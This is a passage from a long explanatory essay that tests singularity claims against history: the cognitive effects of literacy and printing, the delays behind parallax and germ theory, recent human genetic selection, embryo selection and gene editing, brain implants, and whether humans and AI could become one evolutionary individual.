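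In *Orality and Literacy* (1982), the American scholar Walter Ong made the stronger claim that writing changes the consciousness of the people who use it, so that they can analyse and abstract in ways that people in purely oral cultures do not. He relied heavily on interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria conducted in Central Asia in the early 1930s. Luria told people that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many who could not read replied that they had never been there. People with a little schooling usually answered that the bears were white. But they had also taken classes and often worked on new collective farms, so Luria could not tell whether reading had made the difference.

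### A script learned without school

The Vai of north-western Liberia gave psychologists a way to separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling. Early in the nineteenth century the Vai invented a script whose characters stand for syllables, and they have taught it to one another ever since without schools or professional teachers, usually through a friend or relative. *Literacy without Schooling* (Scribner and Cole, 1978) reports that 20 to 25% of Vai men could read and write the script. Others could read some Arabic, mostly from the Qur'an, and about 6% had learned English at school, according to *Setting Up Shop and the Early Use of Ethnographic Psychology*, a later account by Cole's laboratory (LCHC). Learning the Vai script gave access to no special body of knowledge, so men who could read it lived much like their neighbours who could not.

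Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole did fieldwork between 1973 and 1978 and published a book about it in 1981, which Spinuzzi (2018) reviews in *Reading :: The Psychology of Literacy*. They gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults and used the answers to account for other experiences that might affect thinking. They first tested general reasoning, then knowledge about language, and finally designed tasks based on what they had seen Vai readers do with the script.

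| Task | What people had to do | Result for people literate in Vai |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Draw a conclusion from given statements | No significant gain |
| Sorting | Group things in several ways and explain the groups | No significant gain in the 1978 report, though Cole and Cole mention one for geometric figures |
| Grammar | Say what was wrong with a faulty sentence | Small gain |
| Explaining a game | Describe a new board game to someone who had never seen it | Much fuller explanations, both in person and by letter |
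| Listening | Repeat sentences spoken slowly, one syllable at a time | Advanced readers did best |
| Picture puzzles | Combine the names of pictured objects into a new word or phrase | Large gain, though non-readers solved about half of one example |

Scribner and Cole traced the gains to particular habits. Writers of Vai letters often begin by telling the recipient what kind of message to expect, and people who could write such letters usually introduced the board game the same way, by saying it was a race between two players. The listening result comes from the script, which has no spaces between words and no marks for tone, so readers say a string of syllables aloud in different ways until they recognise words. When Scribner and Cole played sentences with pauses between whole words instead of syllables, readers had no advantage.

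Vai literacy did not improve general reasoning, while schooling did improve scores on the same tests. The Vai who learned the script chose to do so, and they may have been quicker or keener than their neighbours. That would have raised their scores even if reading had no effect, so the lack of a difference in reasoning is more convincing. The gains in explaining a game are a little less certain for the same reason, although people with more experience of reading and writing Vai were more likely to introduce the game properly. On every task, some people who could not read at all scored highly.

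Even the benefit of schooling may be narrower than it looks. Cole and other colleagues gave similar tests in Yucatán, Mexico, where they could compare people of the same age with different amounts of schooling. Those with more schooling were better at sorting things into categories, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers made the categories obvious. Everyone did about equally well on problems based on everyday relations between things. The researchers compared a school test to a test of carpentry. A good carpenter measures well and has steady hands, but we wouldn't expect carpentry to make him a skilled electrician or ballet dancer.

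Goody replied in 1987 that such tests measure the short-term effects of literacy on individuals, while its most important effects build up in a culture over generations. Scribner and Cole had themselves warned against confusing the two. The Vai used their script for letters, business records and lists of funeral gifts, and a few wrote family histories, but they had no tradition of producing texts for a wide public, so their case can't show how a library affects a society. Goody wrote that abstract knowledge could accumulate once people no longer had to store it in memory (extract in *Goody on the Differences between Orality and Literacy*, New Learning Online). The Vai study doesn't refute that claim, but it is strong evidence against the idea that learning to read is enough to reorganise a person's thinking.

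### Eisenstein and Johns on printing

Before 1450, one man needed about a year to copy a Bible, according to Boston University's *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024). Around then, Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, and by 1500 the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. The American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that printing transformed scholarship by giving scholars more books to compare, making the copies of each book more alike, and helping knowledge survive. Copyists tended to add mistakes with each new copy, while a printer could collect corrections from readers and publish a better edition.

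Printing let a student own competing sets of astronomical tables and check them against the sky. In 1563 the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, then 16, compared two printed sets with a close approach of Jupiter and Saturn. The older tables were wrong by about a month, and those based on Copernicus's theory by a few days. Brahe saw that astronomers needed better observations, and he spent his life making them, without a telescope.

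In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), the British historian Adrian Johns objected that printing did not by itself make books reliable. He described a trade full of piracy, careless printing and disputes over authorship. Within months of Galileo's first report of his telescope observations in 1610, a Frankfurt printer issued an unauthorised edition with crude woodcuts in place of the original engravings of the Moon. In 1712 Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published the star observations of John Flamsteed, the Astronomer Royal, against his will. Flamsteed later obtained about 300 of the 400 copies and burned most of their contents. Johns concluded that readers could trust print only after printers, booksellers and learned societies had spent generations developing ways to judge it.

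The two historians continued the argument in the *American Historical Review*, Johns in *How to Acknowledge a Revolution* (2002) and Eisenstein in *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited* (2002). Both thought that print eventually helped scholars to build on one another's work, but they disagreed about how much of the credit belonged to the press itself. Printers in China had movable type by around 1000 CE, but it did not have the same consequences there. This supports Johns, who gave the press less credit, but only slightly, because a Chinese printer needed thousands of different characters and could often print more cheaply from carved wooden blocks.

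### Cities with and without presses

In *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), the economist Jeremiah Dittmar tried to measure the effect of printing by comparing the growth of 495 European cities between 1500 and 1600. Of these, 135 had a press by 1500. After allowing for size, ports, rivers, universities and political institutions, he found that the cities with presses grew by an extra 0.19 on a logarithmic scale. A city that would otherwise have grown from 10,000 people to 13,000 would have reached about 15,700. The cities with presses had not grown significantly faster between 1400 and 1500. If presses caused the difference and did not hold back other cities, they account for 18% of all city growth between 1500 and 1600.

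Printers might have picked cities that were going to grow anyway, so Dittmar also estimated the effect of a press using cities' distance from Mainz. Most early printers had learned the trade from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices, and they kept the recipe for the metal type secret. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early. If being near Mainz helped a city grow only by bringing it a press, the extra growth of nearby cities was due to their presses. By this estimate, a press would have made a city 79% larger, and printing would account for 68% of all city growth.

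This second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 0.01 to 1.15, or from almost no effect to a city three times the size. The method also assumes that cities near Mainz had no advantage before Gutenberg, and the figures for 1400 to 1500 are too imprecise to show this. They suggest that these cities grew faster in that century too, but the difference was not statistically significant, and an earlier version of the analysis suggested they grew more slowly. Dittmar repeated the calculation using distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg and found no significant effect for any of them, which makes it less likely that the Mainz result is a coincidence.

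Most of the gain went to ports. In the sample Dittmar could follow from 1300 to 1800, only 16 ports had early presses, and they grew far faster than other ports between 1500 and 1600. Inland cities with presses had a small advantage that could easily be due to chance. Dittmar's explanation is that merchants profited most from printed books on arithmetic and bookkeeping. The earliest known book of this kind, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young people going into trade, and hundreds of merchants' manuals followed by 1550.

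City growth is a reasonable sign of prosperity in this period. More people died in cities than were born there, so cities grew only when they attracted migrants, usually with better wages. But city growth is a poor measure of understanding. A merchant who had worked through an arithmetic book could calculate the interest on an unfamiliar loan, while another might just look it up in a printed table, and both would have helped their city grow. Copernicus's book, which a Nuremberg printer published in 1543, changed what people understood about the heavens but can hardly have brought many migrants to Nuremberg. Reading could even contribute to a city's decline, because presses spread the religious disputes behind wars that emptied several cities.

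Some individuals did learn more. Thomas Platter, born in 1499, wandered penniless across Europe and began his formal schooling at 18. At one of his early schools, nine teachers lectured at once in one room, nobody had a printed book, and pupils had to copy every text from dictation. He later worked as a ropemaker in Zurich to pay for books, taught himself Greek and Hebrew, and became a professor and a printer. But books were slow to replace personal teaching in the crafts. The first known published instructions for casting type appeared in 1540, about ninety years after Gutenberg began to print.

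### The telescope and the distance to a star

Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift against more distant ones as the Earth moves round the Sun. This shift, called parallax, is larger for nearer stars. Galileo began observing the sky with a telescope in 1609, but astronomers had no reliable measurement of a star's parallax until 1838, when the German astronomer Friedrich Bessel published one for a faint star called 61 Cygni.

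The shift was much smaller than early astronomers had hoped. Bessel measured 0.314 seconds of arc, about the apparent width of a small coin 13 kilometres away. Brahe's best naked-eye observations were accurate to about one minute of arc, nearly 200 times as large. Early telescopes magnified the stars but were not nearly precise enough to measure the shift in their positions.

Astronomers also needed more theory. In the 1720s the English astronomer James Bradley looked for parallax and found a different shift, of about 20 seconds of arc. He realised that the Earth's motion changes the direction from which starlight seems to come, just as rain seems to slant towards someone who is running. He later discovered that the Earth's axis nods slightly. Astronomers had to know about both effects and correct for them before they could recognise a shift of a third of a second.

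Bessel's instrument came from the Munich workshop of Joseph Fraunhofer, one of the best lens makers of the age. Its main lens was in two halves, which Bessel slid apart until the image of 61 Cygni lay on top of the image of a fainter star beside it. The distance between the halves gave him the angle between the stars. He took readings for more than a year. The Prussian state paid for his observatory. He had also spent years working through Bradley's records from Greenwich. Two other astronomers published parallaxes for different stars at almost the same time, a sign that the measurement had only recently become possible.

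Long before 1838, Newton's theory of gravity had persuaded most astronomers that the Earth moves, and Bradley's discovery had provided direct evidence. Bessel's result added a distance, showing that even a nearby star is about ten light years away.

### The microscope and disease

By contrast, people saw microbes long before they had a theory about them. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek, a Dutch cloth merchant, reported tiny living things in water in 1676 and later found more in the plaque on his teeth. Doctors began to accept that microbes cause disease only in the 1860s. In 1861, Louis Pasteur published his main experiments on where microbes come from, 185 years after Leeuwenhoek's first report. Leeuwenhoek's readers knew that microbes existed but not what they did, much as readers of the four-colour proof know that the theorem is true but not why.

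A lack of good microscopes explains part of the delay. Leeuwenhoek's best lenses magnified more than 250 times, but he kept his methods to himself, and most other microscopes gave blurred images with coloured edges until the 1830s. Yet Pasteur's most famous experiment needed little more than a flask. He boiled broth in a flask with a long, bent neck that let in air but trapped dust, and the broth stayed clear for months. When he tipped the flask so that the broth touched the dust, it soon filled with microbes. These had come from other microbes in the dust, not from the broth or the air itself.

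This still did not prove that microbes cause disease, since they might grow in bodies that are already sick. In 1876 the German doctor Robert Koch grew anthrax bacteria outside the body through several generations, until little or nothing else from the original animal could have remained. He then injected them into healthy mice, which died of anthrax. Many doctors had thought of illness as an imbalance in the body or an effect of bad air. Koch's method let them test the idea that each infection has its own cause.

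Institutions helped turn the idea into a practice. Wine, beer and silk producers wanted to know what was ruining their products, and Pasteur investigated. In Glasgow, the surgeon Joseph Lister read Pasteur's work and began treating wounds with carbolic acid to kill microbes. Lister's hospital kept records, so he could report that 16 of his 35 amputation patients had died before the change and 6 of 40 afterwards. He was comparing different years, so other improvements may have contributed. Patients benefited whether or not they understood the theory, which schoolchildren now learn in an afternoon.

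The two delays give some support to each side of the argument about how far thinking alone can go. A glassblower could have made Pasteur's flask in 1700, so a cleverer person might have shortened the wait for germ theory by a century, as Anissimov would expect. But even the cleverest person in 1700 could not have measured the distance to 61 Cygni, because the lenses did not exist, which supports Kelly's view that thinking alone is not enough.

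### Shared knowledge and individual minds

In each of these cases, people collectively came to know far more, while their individual powers of reasoning changed much less. Vai people who could read reasoned about as well as neighbours who could not, and a student doesn't need a better mind than Leeuwenhoek's to learn germ theory. Individual performance can change somewhat, as average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. Schooling is one likely cause, but researchers still disagree about how much of the rise reflects better general reasoning. The history is encouraging if the promise is that living humans will understand more with the brains they have. It gives little reason to expect better tools to produce people with new powers of thought, although defenders of the singularity object that none of these tools changed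 the thinker.

The cases differ most in what people had to wait for. Greek writers needed time to compare their traditions, merchants could use a printed arithmetic book almost at once, and astronomers had a clear question for centuries before they had an instrument to answer it with. The delays also depend heavily on which discoveries are chosen. Galileo, for example, found four moons of Jupiter within months of building his first telescopes, and by the end of 1610 he had seen that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which ruled out the Ptolemaic model of its path.

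These examples are all famous successes, so they benefit from hindsight, as Anissimov's list of inventions did. Few people remember the Mycenaean script for its effect on thought. Telescopes also led the American astronomer Percival Lowell to map hundreds of canals on Mars that did not exist. A list of delays cannot include the longest ones, because nobody has found those explanations yet.

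## How technology changes human bodies and genes

Writing, printing and the telescope hardly changed people's powers of reasoning, but some technologies did change human genes. Farming changed genes most, because it altered what people ate, which diseases they caught and how closely they lived together. If "next stage" means that humans themselves evolve, farming is the best precedent. Nobody intended the changes, and they took thousands of years. Advocates of the singularity expect people to make much larger changes on purpose within decades, by choosing embryos, editing genes or connecting brains to computers.

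### Milk and lactase

Babies produce lactase, an enzyme that breaks down lactose, the main sugar in milk. Most people make much less of it after early childhood, and as adults they may get cramps and diarrhoea if they drink a lot of milk. Others keep producing it all their lives because they carry a particular genetic variant. Itan, Powell and colleagues (2009) point out in *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* that this variant probably gives no advantage without a supply of fresh milk. People created the conditions for it to spread when they began keeping cattle, sheep and goats. Biologists call this gene–culture coevolution.

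*Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe* (2022) gives evidence against the obvious explanation, that the variant spread because people who could digest milk were better fed. Archaeologists and geneticists collected data on 6,899 traces of animal fat in pottery from 554 sites. Farmers in most of Europe used milk from the beginning, but the variant became reasonably common only thousands of years later, around 2000 BC. It also spread no faster where people used more milk. In modern Britain, about 92% of the people who lack the variant mainly drink ordinary cow's milk, and they live about as long and have about as many children as everyone else.

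The study's explanation is that milk harmed people who could not digest it only when they were starving or already ill, because diarrhoea that is a nuisance to someone well fed could then kill them. The ancient DNA was 689 times more probable under a model in which selection grew stronger when populations rose and fell sharply, a sign of famine, than under constant selection. It was 284 times more probable under a model based on how densely people lived, a sign of disease. These signs are indirect, and a model based on sunlight also fit the data better than constant selection, so famine and disease are plausible but unproven causes.

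Dairying had similar effects elsewhere. *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* (Stock and Wells, 2023) describes at least four other mutations that let adults digest milk, in parts of Africa, Arabia and South Asia. The paper also describes a cultural solution, which is to make cheese or yogurt. This removes much of the lactose, so people who lack the variants can eat far more dairy. Habits can also change greatly without any genetic change. Few adults in China have the variant, yet the country's milk consumption has grown more than 25-fold in five decades.

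### How fast a variant can spread

A simple formula shows why this kind of evolution is slow. If a variant makes up a share p of all copies of a gene, its odds are p/(1 − p). Suppose each copy leaves a fraction s more descendants than the alternative. The odds are then 1 + s times as large after each generation, so their natural logarithm, the log-odds, rises by about s. The number of generations needed to go from a share p₀ to a share p₁ is therefore

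[ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))] / s.

When a gene variant's frequency rises from 1% to 50%, its log-odds increase by ln 99, or about 4.6. With a selection coefficient of 0.04 per generation, which is strong for humans, this takes 115 generations, or some 3,200 years at 28 years each. European data on milk digestion suggest weaker average selection, between 1.1% and 1.7% per generation, at which the same rise takes between about 7,600 and 11,700 years.

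The formula assumes that s never changes, that a second copy helps as much as the first, and that chance and migration have no effect. None of these assumptions is quite true of the milk variant. One copy is enough to digest milk, for example, so the variant would have spread faster while it was rare and more slowly once it was common. But more realistic assumptions would not shorten thousands of years to decades. With s at 0.04, a variant goes from 1% to 1.04% in one generation, and less than one generation remains before 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

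### Faster evolution since farming began

Milk digestion is one of many recent changes. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the American anthropologist John Hawks recalls telling an archaeologist, as a student, that agriculture should have sped up human evolution. The archaeologist agreed and asked how he could show it. Hawks and his colleagues later answered in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007), using the DNA of living people. When a useful new mutation spreads quickly, a long block of neighbouring DNA spreads with it, because reshuffling between generations hasn't had time to break the block up. Hawks and his colleagues found hundreds of such blocks from the last 40,000 years.

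Mattmiller (2007) reported Hawks's estimate that selection for useful variants over the past 5,000 years was roughly 100 times as fast as in any other period of human evolution. Evolution could not always have gone at that pace, because there would then be nearly 100 times as many very common blocks of DNA as there are, and an implausible number of differences between humans and chimpanzees. Hawks attributes the acceleration to farming and migration, which put people in new conditions, and to larger populations, which produced more mutations, some of them useful. He compares the population growth to buying a hundred times as many lottery tickets.

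Researchers can now look for selection in the DNA of people who lived while it was happening. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) examined DNA from 15,836 ancient people who lived in Europe and the Near East over a span of 18,000 years. They tested whether each of 9.7 million genetic variants had steadily become more or less common, correcting for how closely the people were related. They made this correction because migration can change how common a variant is in a region even if the variant helps no one. They found 479 places in the genome where selection was more than 99% likely, and they estimate the true number is in the thousands.

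The median strength of selection (s) at those 479 places was 0.86%. Akbari and colleagues treat s as the advantage of having two copies of a variant over having none, so the log-odds of the variant's frequency rise by s/2 per generation. At the median strength, a variant would go from a frequency of 10% to about 33% in 10,000 years. Across the whole genome, the researchers attribute only about 2% of changes in how common variants were to steady selection of this kind, and the rest to forces such as chance and fluctuating selection.

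Some genetic variants have become more or less common without moving humans towards any particular form. One that greatly raises the risk of tuberculosis in people with two copies rose in frequency from almost zero to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, perhaps because it protected against another disease. It has since fallen to about 3%. Another variant, which raises the risk of coeliac disease, in which gluten damages the gut, rose from almost zero to about 20% in the last 4,000 years, long after people in the region began to grow wheat.

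### Genes linked to intelligence

Akbari and colleagues also studied traits that depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects. For such traits, geneticists measure how strongly each variant is associated with the trait in living people, then add up the effects of the variants a person carries to get a polygenic score. Over 10,000 years, the average score for body fat fell by about one standard deviation, while the score for intelligence test results rose by 0.74 standard deviations and the score for years of schooling by 0.63. Most of the rise in the intelligence and schooling scores came more than 2,000 years ago. The score for brain volume, which Walker proposed to increase, showed no trend.

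This is the most disputed part of the study, and it does not measure ancient minds. Nobody went to school in the Stone Age, so selection must have acted on something other than schooling. Many of the variants associated with longer schooling today are also associated with less body fat, and selection may have favoured them for that reason. Hawks adds that many of the variants in a score are only markers that people today usually inherit along with the DNA that affects the trait. Ancient people may not have inherited the two together, so the score may predict little about them.

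Researchers also risk mistaking ancestry for biology. *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* explains that if people in one region are taller because they eat better, any variant that happens to be common there will seem to make people tall. In Akbari and colleagues' own data, the score for height showed an overwhelming trend over time, which disappeared once they corrected for ancestry. *Confounding fuels misinterpretation in human genetics* warns that scores built from many weak associations are probably more prone to such errors, and the scores for schooling and intelligence are built this way.

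Akbari and colleagues therefore repeated the schooling test with effects measured in East Asia, where past migrations in Europe could not have produced the same false pattern. The trend remained clear. It was weaker when they used comparisons within families, which largely avoid the problem, and chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about 2% to 3% of the time. The rise in the schooling score seems real, but its cause is unknown. In Iceland, the same score fell over the last century because people with lower scores had more children.

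Other parts of the world have less ancient DNA to study. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) found 31 clear signals of selection among 7,244 people from Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas. This doesn't contradict the larger count, because a smaller sample and different methods would be expected to produce fewer signals. Hawks notes that DNA survives poorly in warm places, which leaves most of Africa's recent evolution unknown.

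### Choosing among embryos

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos and must decide which to transfer to the womb. Clinics have long tested embryos for serious genetic diseases, and several companies now also sell polygenic scores. The average gain from picking the embryo with the highest score is

E(n) × SD × √r² / √2.

E(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, SD is the trait's standard deviation, and r² is the share of the trait's variation that the score explains. The √2 appears because embryos from the same parents resemble one another, so their scores have only half the population's variance. For ten embryos, E(n) is 1.54. IQ's SD is 15, and a 2018 study produced a score that explained about 5% of the variation in intelligence, which makes r about 0.224. The expected gain is then 1.54 × 15 × 0.224 / 1.414, or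 a little over 3.6 points. With a hundred embryos, it rises only to about 6.

Choosing the embryo with the highest polygenic score out of ten raises the score by 1.54/√2, or 1.09 standard deviations, in one generation. That is more than the rise in the intelligence score that Akbari and colleagues found over 10,000 years, though they used a different score. The effect on the trait itself is much smaller because the score explains little of its variation.

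Real gains would usually be smaller. Many couples have fewer than ten healthy embryos, and the chosen one may not lead to a birth. Scores for intelligence also work less well within families, because they partly reflect the kind of home that parents with certain genes provide, which is the same for every embryo. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the top-scoring embryo would yield an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points or 2.5 centimetres of height over the average of the others. In 28 large families with grown children, they found that the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only seven.

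In 2014 Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points, about three times as much. Their estimate matches the formula if the score explains half of all variation in IQ, which would require knowing almost all the genetic causes. For much larger gains, they imagined repeating the selection without waiting for children to grow up. A laboratory would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and choose again. The 130 points that Torres cited was their upper limit for ten rounds. By the same arithmetic, ten rounds with a score that explains 5% of the variation would add about 36 points at most.

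Even that assumes the score keeps working. Each round reshuffles DNA, so the markers in a score gradually separate from the variants that affect the trait. Hawks makes the same objection to using modern scores on ancient people. Selection also uses up the available variation and may produce gene combinations that no living person has and that may be harmful. The laboratory method doesn't exist yet. In September 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University reported making 82 human eggs from skin cells. After fertilisation, about 9% developed for six days, and all of these had abnormal chromosomes.

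Companies are already selling ordinary embryo selection for intelligence. The Guardian reported in 2024 that the American company Heliospect Genomics had told prospective customers to expect more than six IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos. By the formula, that gain would require a score that explains at least 13.5% of the variation within the limits described above. In June 2025 another American company, Nucleus Genomics, began offering to compare up to 20 embryos, including their scores for IQ, for $5,999. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics concluded in 2024 that such screening was not yet appropriate for clinical use. British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos by polygenic score, but late in 2025 the Guardian reported that some British patients were using data protection law to obtain their embryos' DNA data and sending it to an American company for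 scoring.

These services are unlikely to change the population soon. About 2.6% of babies born in the United States in 2023 came from IVF. If parents had used the 5% score to choose each of those babies from ten embryos, the average IQ of all babies born that year would have risen by less than a tenth of a point.

### Editing genes

Choosing an embryo only picks from the combinations that two parents produce, while editing can introduce a variant that neither parent has. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to protect them from HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5. Some people naturally lack a working copy because of a deletion. According to Akbari and colleagues, selection raised the frequency of this deletion from about 2% to 8% in West Eurasia between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago, whereas He Jiankui tried to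 disable the gene in particular children in one step.

His editing made different changes from the natural deletion, and probably not in every cell, so nobody could be sure the girls were protected. There was also little medical reason to take the risk, because other methods already prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. A third child was born in 2019, and a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison. At the end of 2025, these three were still the only publicly confirmed children born from edited embryos.

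Doctors have had much more success with gene editing that affects only the patient. In February 2025 a team in Philadelphia began to treat a baby, KJ Muldoon, whose liver could not clear ammonia from his blood because of a rare genetic disease. The team made a treatment for his particular mutation in about six months and delivered it to his liver in tiny fat particles. He then tolerated more protein and needed less medicine, although it is too early to call him cured. In November 2025 leaders of the FDA, the American drug regulator, described a way to approve such individual treatments without a large trial of each. Muldoon's treatment was not intended to change the cells that will produce his sperm, so any children he has would still inherit a faulty copy of the gene.

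Some companies want to go further and edit embryos. Preventive, an American company that announced itself in October 2025 with about $30 million, says it will study whether this can be done safely. According to The Wall Street Journal, its backers include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Earlier in 2025, three organisations representing gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium. Since late 2015, Congress has used spending laws to stop the FDA from considering any trial involving pregnancy with an edited embryo. A survey of laws and policies published in 2020 found 75 countries that prohibited such pregnancies and none that expressly allowed them.

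Editing one gene would also do little for intelligence, which depends on thousands of variants. Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated in 2025 that changing a handful of variants could greatly lower a person's risk of some common diseases, such as type 2 diabetes. Their calculation assumes that scientists know exactly which variants cause the disease and can change them all without mistakes, and neither is true yet. A change that helps in one century may also do harm in a later one, as the tuberculosis variant suggests.

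### Brain implants and Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil expects the main change to come from electronics. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he forecasts that in the 2030s tiny robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and link the outer layers of the cortex to remote computers. He expects this to multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Starting in 2026, that would mean doubling it about once a year.

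Implants are already common in medicine. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals for the auditory nerve. Newer devices read signals from the brain. In January 2024 the American company Neuralink placed a device with 1,024 electrodes in the brain of Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed below the shoulders, so that he could move a computer cursor by thinking. Within weeks many of the fine threads that hold the electrodes had pulled out of the tissue, and the company had to change its software to recover the lost performance. By January 2026 it reported 21 people in its trials.

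Arbaugh has reached 8 bits per second in a test of how quickly and accurately he can click on squares. On a screen with about a thousand squares, each correct click conveys about 10 bits, so he was clicking correctly about once every 1.25 seconds. His speed was a record for such devices, but he was still trying to beat the company's engineers, who used an ordinary mouse.

Other groups translate attempted speech into text. In 2024 doctors at the University of California, Davis, reported on a man who had almost lost the ability to speak because of motor neurone disease. Using signals from 256 electrodes in his brain, a computer correctly identified 97.5% of his intended words from a vocabulary of 125,000, at about 32 words a minute. The same group reported in 2025 that he was using the system at home at about 56 words a minute, compared with around 150 for ordinary speech. The implant is transformative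 for him, but it restores part of an ability that most people already have.

Implants can also send signals into the nervous system. In a European trial published in October 2025, surgeons placed a chip with 378 light-sensitive elements under the retinas of people who had lost their central vision. After a year, 26 of the 32 people examined could read noticeably smaller letters than before. They needed special glasses to use the implant, which let them see only in black and white and much less sharply than people with healthy eyes.

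| Method | Measured performance | What people use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink cursor control | 8 bits per second | Controlling a computer without hands |
| Davis speech implant | 32 words a minute, later 56 | Speaking through a computer |
| Retinal chip | 26 of 32 people saw better after a year | Reading letters and words |
| Ordinary typing by an expert | About 120 words a minute | Writing |

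A faster connection would not necessarily make people think faster. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology compared tasks such as typing, playing video games and memorising cards, and found that people act on only about 10 bits of information per second, although their senses take in about a billion. If the brain's own decision-making sets this limit, most of the connection's extra capacity would go unused. Kurzweil could answer that his robots are meant to raise the limit itself by adding new layers of thinking, but no implant has yet done anything like this in a healthy person.

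The hardware would also have to improve much faster than it has. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of brain cells scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. If electrodes in people followed the same trend, 1,024 would become about 6,700 by 2045. Neuralink plans to have more than 25,000 per implant by 2028. If it succeeded and the number then doubled every year, each implant would have about 3.3 billion in 2045, one for every five cells in the human cortex. Kurzweil's forecast therefore depends on faster progress than anyone has yet achieved in surgery. AI might help design the devices, but patients must still live with each generation for years before anyone knows whether it is safe.

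### What children inherit

In the 1880s the German biologist August Weismann cut the tails off mice for five generations. All 901 of their young were born with normal tails. Weismann argued that only changes in the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm can pass to offspring. Biologists have since found some exceptions, such as chemical marks on DNA that occasionally pass from parent to child, but the rule holds for almost every technology that changes human bodies or genes.

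| Change | What it alters | What a child receives |
|---|---|---|
| The milk variant | DNA in every cell | A 50% chance of the variant from a parent with one copy |
| A chosen embryo | Which of the parents' genes the person has | Half of those genes, in a new combination |
| An edited embryo | DNA in all or some cells | Possibly the edit, if it reached the eggs or sperm |
| Treatment like Muldoon's | DNA in the liver | The original, faulty variant |
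| A brain implant | Signals to or from the brain | Nothing, unless the child has the operation too |
| Cheese-making or writing | What a person knows | Nothing at birth, but the child can learn it |

Only the first three can cause human evolution as geneticists define it, which is a change over generations in how common inherited variants are. Even inherited changes become diluted. If a person selected as an embryo for an extra 3.6 IQ points had children with someone who wasn't selected, the children would inherit an average of 1.8 of those points, and the grandchildren would inherit half of that. For the gain to last in the population, parents would have to keep selecting embryos, or people with the favoured variants would have to have more children than other people.

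An implant can still affect evolution indirectly, by changing the conditions of selection, as dairying did. Eyeglasses probably weaken selection against poor eyesight by making it less of a handicap in finding a partner or earning a living. Brain implants could have a similar effect if enough people used them, but the genetic changes would take many generations to appear.

Some researchers think this definition of evolution is too narrow, because people inherit language, tools and customs as well as genes. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the study of cultural evolution, argue that culture evolves in its own right because ideas vary, people copy them, and some spread more than others. A cheese recipe can spread across a continent within a lifetime, while the milk variant took thousands of years. Hawks similarly thinks that stories about useful genes leave out the choices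 people made, such as whether to join a growing village or walk away. If parents routinely had implants fitted in every child, it would seem odd to say that humanity had not changed just because newborns still looked the same.

The word "evolution" can fairly include cultural change, and in that broader sense the singularity could well bring a further stage, as cooking, farming and writing did. Machines might make cultural evolution faster or more powerful without starting a new kind of process. The broader sense also includes changes that people can lose, as the Greeks lost writing for centuries after the Mycenaean palaces fell. An implant works only as long as there are surgeons, factories and electricity, while someone who inherits the milk variant can digest milk even after every dairy has closed.

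## Whether humans and AI could become one evolutionary individual

Children don't inherit their parents' implants or apps, so these can't evolve along with human genes. But Paul Rainey, a biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, argues that if every child received a copy of a parent's AI, natural selection could act on the person and the machine together, and the two might eventually become one evolutionary individual. That would be a next stage of evolution comparable to the origin of animals from single cells.

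### How separate organisms became parts

Biologists call such an event a transition in individuality. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a change after which organisms that used to reproduce on their own do so only as parts of something larger. The complex cell is the standard example. Roughly two billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside another microbe, an archaeon. Its descendants are the mitochondria, which release energy from food in the cells of animals, plants and fungi. Mitochondria still divide and have some DNA, but they can't live outside the cell. When the cell divides, both daughter cells receive some of them, so the two partners now reproduce together.

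Many-celled bodies arose when the offspring of a single cell stayed together. In an animal, only eggs and sperm have descendants in the next generation, and the other cells support them. In cancer, a cell goes back to multiplying for itself. Selection within the body then favours the cells that divide fastest, even though they may kill the animal they depend on.

Some insect colonies have gone through a similar change. In a honeybee hive, the queen lays nearly all the eggs while her daughters gather food and defend the nest. The hive reproduces by splitting. The old queen leaves with a swarm, and a daughter takes her place. Yohay Carmel's *Human societal development* compares ants and bees to cells that can move about.

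A "fraternal" transition joins relatives, as in bodies and hives. An "egalitarian" transition joins unlike partners, as in the complex cell, although the partners need not end up equal. A transition joining humans and AI would be egalitarian. Relatives have a reason to cooperate, because a worker bee that raises her sisters helps pass on genes she shares with them. The main thing to explain in a fraternal transition is how the group began to reproduce as a group. In an egalitarian one, each partner already reproduces, and the difficulty is getting the next generation to inherit both together.
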